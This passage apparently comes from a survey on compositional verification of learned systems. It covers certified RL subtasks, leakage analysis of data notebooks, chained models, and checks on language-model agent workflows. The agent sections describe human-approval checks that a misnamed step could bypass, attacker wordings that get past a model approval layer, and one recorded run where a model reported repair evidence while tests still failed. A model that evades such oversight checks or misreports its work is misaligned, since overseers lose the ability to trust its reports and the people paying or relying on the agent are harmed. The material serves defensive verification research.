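The nine-room study proved a guarantee of only 33%, which is of little practical use, though the single policy had no guarantee at all. A three-part route needs 98.3% from each part to reach 95%, and the best subtask was far below that. The policies may perform much better than their certificates guarantee. The three policies never touched a wall in the plotted runs, and Žikelić and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be loose. They also acknowledge that the method may fail to return a policy at all. The labyrinth study, by contrast, reached its 95% target but did not prove it.

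Later work has kept the same basic approach. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes the state of the art as alternating between training a certificate and searching for counterexamples, and studies how to reclaim guarantees after a system changes. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) covers learning a policy and a certificate together for continuous-time systems, with a probability bound of the same form as 1 − 1/λ.

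### Who chooses the subtasks

In the labyrinth study, a person supplies the entry and exit conditions, and the algorithm chooses the route and the probabilities. The method of Žikelić and colleagues translates a formal task description into a graph of subtasks. The description can require the system to reach a region, stay within certain states on the way, do one thing after another, or do either of two things. This method seems more automatic, but the researchers still had to add the room centres themselves, because "reach the far corner and avoid the walls" translates into a single subtask, which is the one that failed.

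They did not have to know which route would work, however. The simplest route, through the bottom right room, could not be verified, but the algorithm found another. Offering many possible subtasks and letting the verifier choose from them is safer than committing to one sequence, though it takes more computing time.

The boundaries between subtasks matter as much as the number of subtasks. For the rolling ball, an exit state must be within half a metre of a given point, with a speed of at most 0.5 metres per second. If the designer had left speed out of the exit condition but kept it in the next subtask's entry condition, the first policy could succeed by sending the ball through the doorway at 3 metres per second, and the second policy's guarantee would not apply.

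Neary and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the exit states of one subtask either all lie within the entry states of another or do not overlap with them. A designer who finds a partial overlap can narrow the exit condition, so that the first policy has to slow the ball down, or widen the entry condition, so that the second policy has to handle a ball that arrives fast. Either change makes one policy's task harder and may lower a success probability that the rest of the route depends on.

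The system must also detect when it has reached an exit state. A policy that receives only images may not be able to do this, and Neary and colleagues assume that some mechanism ends each subtask at the right moment. In a real building, that mechanism might be a perception component, and the proof would need a contract for it too.

The algorithm in the labyrinth study revises only the probabilities and the route. If a subtask is impossible as stated, a person has to redefine it. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025), which cites work by both research groups, describes an attempt to revise the specifications themselves automatically.

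## A prediction pipeline from raw data to chained models

Engineers who make predictions from tables of data rarely write entry and exit conditions for each stage before training, as the designers of the labyrinth did for each subtask. For example, a hospital may want to predict how long each new patient will stay. A short program cleans a table of past patients, a learning algorithm fits a model to the cleaned table, and a bed planner uses the model's predictions to reserve beds. Each stage relies on the output of the one before it, but usually nobody has written down what that output must satisfy.

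### Checking the code that prepares the data

The cleaning program is the easiest stage to verify because people wrote it and can read it, but its mistakes are easy to overlook. If the code mixes up two date formats, the learning algorithm produces a worse model instead of failing. In *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, Urban (2024) calls such mistakes "insidious silent bugs".

Static analysis examines a program's text without running it. Urban works with a form called abstract interpretation, which replaces exact values with over-approximations that are easier to compute. Such an analysis is sound by construction, but some of its warnings may be false.

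One use is to work out a precondition for the cleaning code. *Static Analysis of Data Transformations in Jupyter Notebooks* (Negrini, Shabadi and Urban, 2023) presents a way to infer from a program what shape its input tables must have. For example, if the hospital's code reads the columns "age" and "admission date", any table it receives must contain both.

### Scaling before the split

The hospital tests its model on patient records it has set aside. The test score is a fair guide to how the model will perform on new patients only if those records had no influence on training. Data scientists call such influence data leakage. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) states the requirement as non-interference, meaning that training must be entirely independent of the evaluation data.

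These four lines break the requirement:

```
scaled = scale(table)
train, test = split(scaled)
model = fit(train)
score = evaluate(model, test)
```

Here `scale` turns the lowest age in the table into 0 and the highest into 1. If four patients are aged 20, 40, 60 and 100, and the split sets aside the oldest for testing, the three training patients get the values 0, 0.25 and 0.5. If the test patient were 80 instead, the training values would be 0, 0.33 and 0.67, so the training data depend on the test patient.

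The remedy is to split first and take the limits from the training rows alone:

```
train, test = split(table)
limits = find_limits(train)
model = fit(scale(train, limits))
score = evaluate(model, scale(test, limits))
```

The training patients now get the values 0, 0.5 and 1 regardless of the test patient's age, and the test patient gets 2. A value above 1 is acceptable because the hospital will also admit patients who are older than anyone in its training data.

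Scaling too early often changes the score very little, but Yang and colleagues give an example of another leak that changes it a great deal. They generated 200 rows of random numbers with 10,000 columns and gave each row a random yes-or-no label, so the expected accuracy of any model on new rows was 50%. Their code used all 200 rows to pick the 25 columns that best matched the labels, then split the table into training and test rows. The reported accuracy was 76% because some columns matched the labels by chance, and the code had favoured those that matched in the test rows too.

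### How often analysers find leakage

Yang and colleagues built a static analyser for Jupyter notebooks, documents that hold code in separate cells. It works in four steps:

1. Classify the operations that change each table. Replacing missing values with a fixed number handles each row separately. Finding a column's maximum combines rows, so it can carry information from one to another.
2. Follow the data through the program and record which tables are likely to share rows.
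3. Find the calls that train or evaluate a model, and trace their data back to the source.
4. Report any of three patterns. In preprocessing leakage, information from test rows reaches the training data through an operation that combines rows. In overlap leakage, training and test data share rows. In multi-test leakage, the program evaluates models repeatedly on the same data and keeps no fresh data for a final test.

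Repeated testing matters because people choose between models by their scores. If 20 models are scored on one test set, the best model's lead is probably due partly to luck.

The researchers ran the analyser on notebooks from the code-sharing site GitHub, in projects created in September 2021. The table shows the share of notebooks in which it reported each kind of leakage:

| Notebooks | Number | Preprocessing | Overlap | Multi-test | Any |
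|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 107,603 | 12.3% | 6.5% | 18.5% | 29.6% |
| Popular | 920 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 15.9% | 20.9% |
| Tutorials | 1,157 | 3.9% | 2.9% | 11.3% | 16.2% |
| Course assignments | 7,576 | 13.9% | 7.4% | 22.0% | 33.0% |

About a third of notebooks that scale their data had preprocessing leakage. The rate was 56% among the most popular entries to two contests on the site Kaggle. These contests give entrants the test rows without the answers, and entrants often join the training and test tables before processing them.

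The true rate of leakage on GitHub may well be higher than 29.6%. Yang and colleagues checked 100 notebooks by hand and found leakage in 40. On the 94 that the analyser could process, 40 of its 41 reports were correct, but it missed 19 of the 59 problems. People also miss leaks, and the researchers had to correct their own first labels for seven notebooks. In preprocessing leakage, an average of 293 lines of code separate the source of the leak from the training step.

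These figures don't show that a third of published scores are badly wrong. Some multi-test warnings are false because the final test data are kept outside the notebook. When the researchers removed leaks from some notebooks in their collection, accuracy often changed little or not at all. They could not measure the effect systematically because public notebooks are hard to rerun.

### Proving that no leakage exists

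A notebook with no warnings from this analyser may still contain data leakage. For example, the analyser normally treats two tables cut from the same source as non-overlapping, so it misses a split that puts rows 1 to 100 in one table and everything from row 51 onwards in the other. Yang and colleagues accept this because such mistakes are very rare and stricter rules would raise more false alarms.

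Subotić, Bojanić and Stojić (2022) built what they believe was the first static detector of leakage in data science code, and made it light enough to run while someone is working in a notebook. In *Abstract Interpretation-Based Data Leakage Static Analysis*, Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban derive a sound analysis from a mathematical definition of what the program does. They aim to prove, before anyone trains a model, that the program has no leakage. Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković report trying the analysis on 2,111 Kaggle notebooks.

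In the four-patient example, such a proof must show that the training data don't depend on the test patient. For each value, a sound analysis can keep a set of source rows that includes every row the value might depend on. In the faulty program, each scaled age depends on all four rows, so the training data depend on the test patient. In the corrected program, the training ages depend only on the first three rows. If the analysis can't determine which rows an operation uses, it must include them all, which may cause a false alarm.

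Yang and colleagues doubt that a sound analysis would be practical against programmers who deliberately hide leakage, because it would reject too much legitimate code. Sound analysis could still be practical for ordinary notebooks, whose authors have no reason to disguise what they do.

Notebooks add a difficulty because users can run cells in any order. Suppose one cell splits the table and a later one scales the whole table to draw a chart. The notebook is correct when run from top to bottom. If the user then reruns the split, the new training rows come from the scaled table. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) identifies execution order as a source of leakage and describes three static approaches to detecting it. One, by Negrini and colleagues, combines the table operations from all cells into a single graph in the order they run.

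Even a proof about the code does not account for what the data mean. If one patient appears in the table twice, a random split may put one record in the training set and the other in the test set, even though no operation mixed rows. A column such as "total bill" causes a different problem, because it reveals the length of stay but is unknown at admission. Yang and colleagues exclude both problems from their analysis because detecting them requires understanding the data.

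They suggest that, where possible, an outside evaluator should keep the test data and never show them to the developers. Training then can't depend on the test data, whatever the code does. But the evaluator must know the data well enough to split them properly, and must not repeatedly report scores to the developers.

### A better model that makes the system worse

Suppose a new model has a lower average error on the hospital's leak-free test. The bed planner may still do worse with it. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call this a self-defeating improvement. One model gets better on its own test, but a second model that uses its output gets worse, even after being retrained on the new output.

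They demonstrated it with a system for detecting cars and pedestrians from two cameras mounted side by side. A neural network estimates the disparity of each point, which is how far the point shifts between the left and right images. A fixed formula converts this to depth:

depth = C / disparity,

where C depends on the cameras. The resulting points form a three-dimensional map of the scene. One network looks for cars in it, and another looks for pedestrians.

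The researchers trained the disparity network in two ways. The original version, u, minimised the average error in depth, and the new version, u′, minimised the average error in disparity. On the disparity test, the average error fell from 1.28 with u to 1.21 with u′. They then trained two designs of each detector on the output of each version. The scores are average precision in 3D, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is better:

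| Detector | With u | With u′ | With true disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

When Wu and colleagues scored the same detections as seen from above, all four detectors did worse with u′. Scores for cars fell by only about one point, and the table doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. However, the results for both designs agree on both measures, and the drop of nearly seven points for one pedestrian detector is harder to attribute to chance.

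The formula for depth explains the result for cars. If C is 400, a car 10 metres away has a disparity of 40, and a car 40 metres away has a disparity of 10. Underestimating each disparity by 1 puts the near car at 10.3 metres and the far one at 44.4. Training on disparity penalises these two errors equally, but only the error of 4.4 metres is likely to matter to the detector. Within 20 metres, the average disparity error fell from 1.32 with u to 1.21 with u′. Beyond 20 metres, it rose from about 1.1 to 1.2, and most cars are fairly far away.

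That can't explain the result for pedestrians, because the researchers scored only those within 20 metres, where u′ is more accurate. But they trained the detectors on pedestrians at all distances, and the more distant examples were noisier with u′. When they trained only on nearby pedestrians, the detectors scored higher with u′ than with u, at 34.20 against 30.53 for Point-RCNN and 46.14 against 44.10 for Frustum PointNet. Point-RCNN's 34.20 was only about what it had scored with u and the full training set.

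### Where the loss comes from

Wu and colleagues divide the final model's avoidable error into three parts. Let L be its expected loss and L* the lowest loss that any system could achieve. Let L₁ be the lowest loss possible for a final model that has to work with the earlier model's output, and L₂ the lowest for a final model of the chosen type. Then

L − L* = (L₁ − L*) + (L₂ − L₁) + (L − L₂).

- L₁ − L* is the upstream error. It grows when the earlier model discards information that the final model needs, as probably happened with distant cars. Similarly, an image model that gets better at separating cats from dogs may start to represent all dogs alike, which would harm a later model that identifies breeds.
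- L₂ − L₁ is the downstream approximation error. It grows when the new output calls for a more complicated final model than the chosen type allows, for example a curved boundary between two classes when the model can only draw straight ones.
- L − L₂ is the downstream estimation error. It grows when a good final model of the chosen type exists but the available training examples aren't enough to find it.

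The researchers attribute the pedestrian result to one of the two downstream errors, without determining which.

A system with two earlier models can also fail when those models start making the same errors. Suppose the hospital uses two models to predict long stays. Model A wrongly predicts a long stay for 20% of patients, and model B does so for a different 10%. Neither ever misses a long stay. The planner reserves a bed for a long stay only when both models predict one, so it is always right. An engineer then replaces A with a new version that gives the same predictions as B. This halves A's error rate to 10%, but the planner is now wrong for 10% of patients. Retraining the planner on these predictions can't restore its perfect record, because its two inputs are now identical.

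### Why a lower average error is not refinement

As with the retrained network in the water tank, a lower average error doesn't show that the new disparity network, u′, refines the old one. A contract for the disparity network could set a separate limit, say 1.15, on the average error for points beyond 20 metres. The original network meets that limit but u′ doesn't, so an engineer would know before retraining any detector that u′ was not a valid replacement.

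Refinement preserves only the properties someone has proved about the next component. If the bed planner never runs out of beds as long as every prediction is within one day, it also never runs out when every prediction is within half a day. The planner may still perform worse in other respects, for example by leaving more beds empty. If the planner is a trained model and engineers retrain it, it becomes a new component and the old proof no longer applies. Retraining made one of the pedestrian detectors much worse, for example, even though u′ was more accurate at the distances that counted.

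Wu and colleagues trace the problem to the lack of explicit specifications for trained models. They suggest restricting a model's outputs, for instance by calibrating its probabilities, so that upgrading it changes less for the models that use those outputs. In 2021 they left to future work the development of tools for diagnosing such failures and the question of whether making one model fairer could make a later one less fair.

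### Limits on small changes

Engineers may also want to know how far a small input error can spread through a pipeline. Suppose a change in the patient's data changes the stay model's output by at most twice as much, and a change in that output changes the planner's output by at most three times as much. Call the stay model f and the planner g. For two inputs x and x′ that differ by 0.01,

|g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))| ≤ 3 × |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ 3 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.06.

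Each team can establish its own factor without seeing the other's component. The limits are sound, but they loosen quickly as stages are added. With ten stages that each have a factor of 2, the combined factor is 1,024, so the same change of 0.01 could in theory grow to 10.24. That limit is useless if the final output is a probability, which can't change by more than 1.

Multiplying the stages' factors can overestimate how much a pipeline enlarges a change in its input, because stages are often sensitive to different things. Let f turn (a, b) into (2a, b), and let g turn (a, b) into (a, 3b). Their factors are 2 and 3, so the product is 6. But together they turn (a, b) into (2a, 3b), whose true factor is only 3, because f enlarges changes in a and g enlarges changes in b.

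Intervals lose information in a similar way when a verifier cuts a network into blocks. Writing each neuron as a formula in the original inputs keeps more of that information but makes composition harder. The formulas include details of how each stage works, and changing an early stage means recalculating the formulas for later ones.

A step that makes a yes-or-no decision has no finite factor. If the planner reserves a bed whenever the predicted stay is at least 3 days, a change in the prediction from 2.999 to 3.001 reverses the decision. The stay model's limit can still rule out a reversal when the prediction is far enough from the threshold. An input change of 0.01 moves the prediction by at most 0.02, so it can't reverse a decision based on a prediction of 3.05.

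*Robustness Contracts for Scalable Verification of Neural Network-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Naik and Nuzzo, 2020) expresses such limits as contracts. In the simplest case, the assumption limits the change in the input and the guarantee limits the change in the output. The framework covers several earlier definitions of robustness, including local robustness, and applies to perception networks and to neural network controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

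Naik and Nuzzo give a sound and complete algorithm for one class of these contracts, so it can decide whether a single network satisfies any contract in that class. The algorithm searches for a violation using Lagrangian duality, which replaces strict constraints with penalties for breaking them. It does not tighten the bound that comes from multiplying limits across stages.

Adding logical rules between models can sometimes give a tighter limit. Suppose every patient in intensive care stays in the hospital at least three days. One classifier estimates the probability that a patient needs intensive care, and another estimates the probability of a stay that long. If no allowed input change can push the intensive-care probability below 0.9, the rule implies that the probability of a long stay is also at least 0.9, even if the stay classifier's own estimate could fall to 0.4. This holds only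 if the rule is true and the intensive-care probability is accurate. Calculating the limit may also take a lot of computation when there are many rules, because each added yes-or-no statement doubles the number of combinations.

### Passing safety evidence through development

A pipeline with this many stages produces proofs, test scores and warnings, which different teams often store in different places. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes attaching each result to the component it concerns and combining the results automatically whenever engineers build a new version of the system.

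The basic unit is a record with six fields: the property, a description, the measurement method, the value, the evidence and the context. For example, a record might give an image classifier's accuracy under a particular attack as 0.85. The evidence field includes a cryptographic hash of the model, a short code that changes if the model file changes, so nobody can accidentally attach an old result to a retrained model.

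Zhao calls the rules for combining records a "Composition Calculus", but stipulates them without proving any of them. Their logical status varies:

| Rule | Zhao's example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Merging documents with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.80 gives 0.92 | Arithmetic, under certain conditions |
| Minimum | Combining models with robustness of 0.8 and 0.6 gives 0.6 | Not valid in general |
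| Dependency | A "truthful" chatbot must have accurate documents and good retrieval | Bookkeeping |
| Change of property | A data set free of personal data leads to a test of what the model has memorised | Bookkeeping that calls for new evidence |

The weighted average comes from an illustrative chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. Its 8,000 documents have a factual accuracy of 0.95, and engineers add 2,000 with an accuracy of 0.80:

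(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) / 10,000 = 0.92.

If the two values are the true shares of accurate documents and no document appears twice, 92% of the merged collection is accurate. The share of users' answers that are based on accurate documents, however, depends on which documents the questions concern. If 60% of questions concern the new documents, only 86% of answers are based on an accurate document.

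Zhao describes the minimum as a conservative rule for models that vote, but it can overestimate their combined robustness. Suppose one model withstands attacks on 80% of images and the other on 60%. Both may withstand them on as few as 40% of images, since 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4. If the combined system follows the wrong model whenever the two disagree, its robustness can be as low as 0.4, which is below the minimum of 0.6. The sum rule from the braking case gives a valid lower limit here.

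Under Zhao's dependency rule, if the claim "truthful" is valid, then someone has verified the accuracy of the documents and the quality of retrieval. A safety argument requires the reverse implication, from the evidence to the claim. The two checks may be necessary, but they aren't sufficient, because a chatbot can find an accurate document and still misreport it. The rule is still useful because it keeps the definition in one place, so engineers can add a third check without rewriting every policy that mentions truthfulness.

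The chatbot example also includes monitoring after release. The error rate rises from 2% to 5% in a sample of 1,000 answers. The policy requires an alert above 3% and a return to the previous version above 4%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3.7% to 6.5%, so the alert is justified, but the true rate could still be below the 4% threshold. Zhao suggests allowing the records to include confidence intervals as well as single values.

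When a component changes, the system rechecks everything that depends on it and reuses stored results for the rest. After a change to the disparity network, the engineers would know to retest the car and pedestrian detectors, and they would find that the car detector's score had fallen from 39.91 to 38.75. If they instead used a rule to calculate that score from the disparity network's score, their records would show an improvement.

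## Language-model agent workflows checked before they run

The hospital's prediction pipeline runs its stages in a fixed order, but an agent, a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, may follow a different sequence of steps each time. Many developers limit the possible sequences by defining a workflow, a graph in which each node is a step and each arrow leads to a step that may come next. A step can be a call to the model, a call to a tool, or a pause for a person's approval. Some steps are routers, which select among several arrows, often based on what the model has just written.

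This workflow pays suppliers:

| Step | Carried out by | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read request | model | email | supplier, amount |
| Retrieve record | tool | supplier | account number, open invoices |
| Draft payment | model | amount, account number, open invoices | payment, summary |
| Approve | person | payment, summary | approval |
| Pay | tool | payment, approval | receipt |

### What the graph alone can settle

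One can check whether every path to "pay" passes through "approve" by deleting "approve" and following the remaining arrows from the start. Here the search stops at "draft payment", so nobody gets paid without approval. If a developer later adds a router that sends urgent requests straight from "draft payment" to "pay", the search will reach "pay" through "read", "retrieve" and "draft payment". The check doesn't depend on how the model behaves, because the search follows every arrow the router could choose.

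One can also use the graph to check whether each step's inputs exist, by listing the variables written so far along each path and comparing them with what the next step reads. For example, if a new route skips "retrieve record" for familiar suppliers, "draft payment" will need an account number that no step on that route has written.

Neither check covers the values of the variables. Suppose a developer inserts a model step after "approve" to convert the payment to the bank's format. Every path still passes through "approve" and every input still exists, but the bank may now receive a different amount from the one the person approved.

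### Agentproof: paths and the order of events

Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, automate the path search for workflows written in four popular agent frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. These describe workflows in very different ways. LangGraph lists nodes and arrows explicitly, for example, while ADK nests agents inside sequential, parallel and looping containers. Agentproof converts them all into the same kind of graph and runs six checks:

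- The start leads to every exit.
- Every step that can be reached can also lead to an exit, so no loop traps the agent forever.
- Every step except an exit has an outgoing arrow.
- Every arrow out of a router has a condition.
- The graph contains a human step.
- Every tool step names its tools.

The human check is weak because one human step anywhere in the graph satisfies it, so the payment workflow would pass even with the urgent shortcut. An optional check runs the stricter search described above for any tools the user lists as sensitive.

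When a check fails, Agentproof prints a path that leads to the fault. In one example, a developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step. The workflow then never sends those emails and reports no error. A test run would reveal this only if it included a normal-priority email.

Users can also write rules about the order of events. Agentproof turns each rule into a finite automaton with a state called "violated", like the error automaton in the TaxiNet case. It then explores every combination of workflow step and automaton state reachable from the start. If any of these combinations includes "violated", some path breaks the rule. A 12-step workflow and a two-state automaton have at most 24 combinations.

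A rule can require less than its wording suggests. One published rule reads "draft email, then eventually human review". The automaton for this kind of rule enters "violated" only if a second draft occurs before any review, so an agent that drafts one email and never has it reviewed doesn't break the rule. Another rule, labelled "deploy approval", requires approval to follow deployment, so approval that comes too late satisfies it. None of the seven forms directly expresses "no payment before approval", although the optional path check covers that case.

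Xavier and colleagues prove that if the search finds no violation, no path through the graph breaks the rule. The search may include paths that the routers would never take, so it may cause false alarms, and they did not measure how many. The proof doesn't cover workflows that run two branches in parallel, because the events of both branches mix and the resulting sequence isn't a path through the graph. Suppose a rule requires the agent to anonymise personal data within three steps of fetching it. Each branch may comply when followed alone, but events from the other branch can delay the anonymising step beyond the three-step limit.

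### What the 18 workflows show

Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 test workflows of 5 to 12 nodes and built typical mistakes into some of them. Agentproof found all the structural defects, which affected five workflows. It also flagged ten workflows for having no human step. The researchers report 75% precision for that check, with one false alarm, which implies that three of the ten were clear omissions and six were cases they consider arguable. The results show that the checks work on known mistakes, but the test doesn't measure how common such mistakes are in real workflows, as the researchers acknowledge.

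Exhaustive search had one small advantage over testing. The researchers generated 180 random runs and checked them against 15 rules. For two common kinds of rule, the search found every violation that appeared in those runs, plus one more.

The six checks are fast enough for practical use. They took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes and 10,713 arrows, far larger than any workflow the researchers had seen in practice.

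The conversion into a graph is a bigger concern, because every result depends on it. Agentproof recovered all nodes and arrows correctly on 27 small test cases, but in LangGraph workflows it recognises a human step by looking for "human" in the name. It would therefore treat a human step called "approve" as a model call and raise a false alarm. More dangerously, it would treat a model step called "humanize_reply" as a human step, and the path check could then accept a route that no person supervises.

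### Lean4Agent: a contract for each model call

Agentproof's graph has no variables, so it can't tell whether a step's inputs exist. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, check this and also give each step a precondition and a postcondition, as in a Hoare triple. They use Lean, the proof language from the braking case:

1. The developer writes a workflow file with an English instruction for each model step.
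2. A language model reads each instruction and writes down its conditions, mostly from a fixed library. Typical conditions are "this variable is a non-empty string" and "this variable is a record with these fields".
3. Lean collects what the earlier steps have established and checks that it implies the next step's precondition. Branches and loops have their own rules.
4. If something is missing, the output names the step and the condition.

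In one faulty workflow, a step searches a paper for evidence and returns a list of "snippets", each with a "text" and a "source". The next step requires "passages", each with a "quote" and a "page", plus a "summary" that no earlier step produces. Lean reports the mismatch before the workflow runs.

The library also has conditions on the workflow as a whole. Some concern the information available to each step. In a failing workflow for repairing software, each step started a new conversation, so the step that verified the repair had no access to the earlier steps' findings. Other conditions encode design advice, such as that a workflow for multiple-choice questions should not let its verdict on one option influence its verdict on the next.

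### The assumption about the model

The proof needs an assumption about the model itself, which Wang and colleagues state openly. For a step with precondition P and postcondition Q, it reads:

if P holds before the step, then there exists a result that satisfies Q.

A Hoare triple is stronger because it requires every result to satisfy Q. "There exists" requires only that the step can succeed, which is true even of a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. The proof therefore shows that the workflow's steps fit together if each one succeeds, but not that any particular run will succeed.

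In the published Lean code, the assumption even covers steps whose postcondition is impossible, such as "x is both empty and non-empty". For those steps, it implies that an impossible result exists, and Lean can prove anything from that contradiction. Limiting the assumption to postconditions that some result could satisfy would prevent this.

Many important conditions, such as "the summary is faithful to the email", have no precise definition. Lean4Agent records these as "custom" conditions. Before the run, Lean checks only that the named variable exists. After the run, another language model judges whether the result fits the condition's English description. In 12 workflows that the researchers examined by hand, 158 of 1,460 conditions needed such a judge, and Lean or ordinary programs could check the rest. The researchers also found that the annotating model had got 36 conditions wrong,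 nearly all by making them too permissive. Correcting them didn't change which workflows passed.

### Do verified workflows perform better?

To find out, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows, then picked three that passed verification and three that failed for each of two tasks. One task was to fix 50 difficult bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. The other was to answer 100 multiple-choice questions about AI papers. Five other language models ran all the workflows:

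| | Bugs fixed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows that passed | 58.3% | 36.6% |
| Workflows that failed | 43.5% | 27.5% |
| Difference in points (95% interval) | 14.8 (10.0 to 19.6) | 9.1 (5.7 to 13.1) |

The intervals make the evidence look stronger than it is, because each comparison involves only six workflows. Even if all three that passed had beaten all three that failed, chance would produce that ranking one time in 20. Using five models doesn't help much, since they all ran the same six workflows. However, the researchers found a similar gap of 11.7 points on the paper questions with new workflows written by GPT-5.4.

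A repair experiment is more convincing because it changed one workflow at a time. When the researchers let steps in the software workflow with fresh conversations see the earlier conversations, its success rate rose from 52% to 62% with one model and from 48% to 60% with another. They also repaired a workflow for answering questions about papers that had failed to pass on the reasons for its judgements, which raised its score from 22% to 43%.

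These gains come largely from good design rules. Of the 40 workflows for paper questions, 21 failed verification, but only eight still failed when the researchers removed the conditions about the workflow as a whole. Lean enforces such rules consistently, but the rules come from experience with what helps a model.

### A correct workflow and a false summary

Workflows that passed verification still left about 42% of the bugs unfixed and answered about 63% of the questions wrongly. For example, Wang and colleagues recorded a run in which a workflow was repairing Django, a widely used web framework, and one step had to verify the repair. The step's only postcondition that could be checked during a run required the "verification evidence" to be a non-empty string. The model wrote some evidence and Lean accepted it, but two tests were still failing. The researchers later used the test results,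 which exposed the error, to rewrite the instruction.

The payment workflow has no such tests. Suppose the amount in the email is 1,200 euros, but the model misreads it as 12,000 and writes in its summary that the amount matches the invoice. The payment has all the required fields, the summary is a non-empty string, and the approver, who sees only these two, clicks "approve". The agent then pays ten times too much, even though it followed the correct path and met every precise condition.

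Better conditions can catch some of these errors. The open invoices come from a database, so ordinary code could require that the payment not exceed the amount outstanding. That would catch the 12,000, unless an open invoice is that large. But if a fraudster sends the email and quotes a real invoice, the request may match the records, and somebody has to judge whether the request is genuine. If the model makes that judgement, its postcondition is another English sentence that Lean can't check.

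### The case for three probabilistic layers

When no proof can rule out an error, one can try to bound how often it occurs. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that safe agents need three separate contracts that set such bounds. In their example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting.

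- The user layer checks the plan against the request and the house rules before the robot looks at its surroundings. It rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours.
- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are ones in which the robot is certified to act. It blocks Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there.
- The functional layer watches the robot's movement and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

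Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption. If each guarantee holds with probability at least 99%, the sum rule from the braking case gives a probability of at least 97% that all three hold. The exact value is the product of the probabilities that the user guarantee holds, that the operational guarantee holds given the user guarantee, and that the functional guarantee holds given both.

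Bensalem and colleagues argue for three layers because the checks have to happen at different times. Nobody can know whether Room 15 is free before observing it, or whether the robot's arm moves safely before it moves. Permission has to come before the robot acts, because many actions can't be undone. They conclude that a design with fewer than three separate checks either runs a check too early or too late, or combines all three in one component, where nobody can audit them separately.

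That conclusion follows largely from their setup, which requires a check at each of the three stages and counts a single program that performs all three checks in turn as a hidden three-layer design. Their practical point still holds, since separate checks are easier to measure and audit. But it's unclear how the three layers apply to agents that only use software. The functional layer limits things like speed and force, which the payment workflow doesn't have. The user layer is also supposed to approve the plan before any observation, but the payment agent can't draft its plan until it has read the supplier's record.

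### Failure rates under attack

A more serious difficulty is that a model call's failure rate depends on the inputs it receives. Suppose the user layer wrongly approves 1% of ordinary requests, but an attacker finds a wording that gets through half the time and sends nothing else. The user guarantee then holds for only 50% of requests. Even if the other layers stay at 99%, the sum rule gives 48%, while the certified figure is still 97%.

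The sum rule still holds, but the measured probabilities no longer apply. An attack may lower several of them at once if all the layers use the same language model. In the labyrinth, Neary and colleagues avoided depending on the mix of inputs by requiring each policy to succeed from every entry state. But nobody can list every email that a payment agent might receive, let alone show that the model handles each one reliably.

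Bensalem and colleagues concede much of this. Engineers would have to measure the probabilities again whenever the model changes. Standard statistical bounds assume independent samples, but each step of an agent depends on the text before it. They therefore call their formulas a "certification target rather than deployable certificates". They propose contracts in which a small departure from the assumption causes only a small loss in the guarantee. This requires a measure of how much two requests differ in meaning, and they acknowledge that none exists for the range of meanings a language model handles. For example, changing one digit in an account number barely alters the text but sends the money to someone else.

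### Limits that survive delegation

Some limits hold however badly the model behaves. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) use contracts to limit the resources an agent may consume, such as tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), tool calls, time and money. They cite a team whose two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill.

An agent with a contract may hand parts of its task to other agents under subcontracts. If the parent's budget for some resource is B and it gives its children budgets b₁ to bₙ, the rule is

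b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B.

A parent agent with 100,000 tokens might give three children 30,000 each and keep 10,000 in reserve. Each child can divide its share in the same way, so the limit holds at every level. When a child finishes early, its unused tokens return to a shared pool. The rule needs no statistics, because software outside the model adds up the tokens.

Actual consumption is harder to control, because a call's token count is available only when the call ends. The software can therefore block an agent's next call but can't stop the current one. Ye and Tan ran a researcher, an analyst and a reporter agent on 50 topics, and the budgets handed out never exceeded the parent's. However, one agent consumed 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000 before the monitor halted it. The "zero violations" they report therefore applies to how budgets were allocated, not to whether each agent stayed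 within its share.

A margin can make up for this. If one call uses at most m tokens and each agent makes one call at a time, an agent can overshoot by at most m, and n agents by at most n × m. With three agents and calls of at most 5,000 tokens, a parent with a budget of 100,000 tokens should hand out no more than 85,000. A developer can enforce the limit m by capping the length of each answer and counting the input tokens before sending them.

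Money is easier to limit because the amount of a payment is known before the tool runs. If the payment agent may spend 1,000 euros a day and delegates 600 to one assistant and 400 to another, a fraudster who deceives both can take at most 1,000 a day. This limit holds whatever emails the assistants receive, as long as a check outside the model runs before each payment.

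## Language-model agents whose tool calls are checked one by one

A spending limit holds however badly a model behaves, because software outside the model checks each payment. Several recent designs extend this approach from payments to everything an agent does. Their developers prove nothing about the model. It can propose any tool call, but the call takes effect only if a small program, the checker, accepts it.

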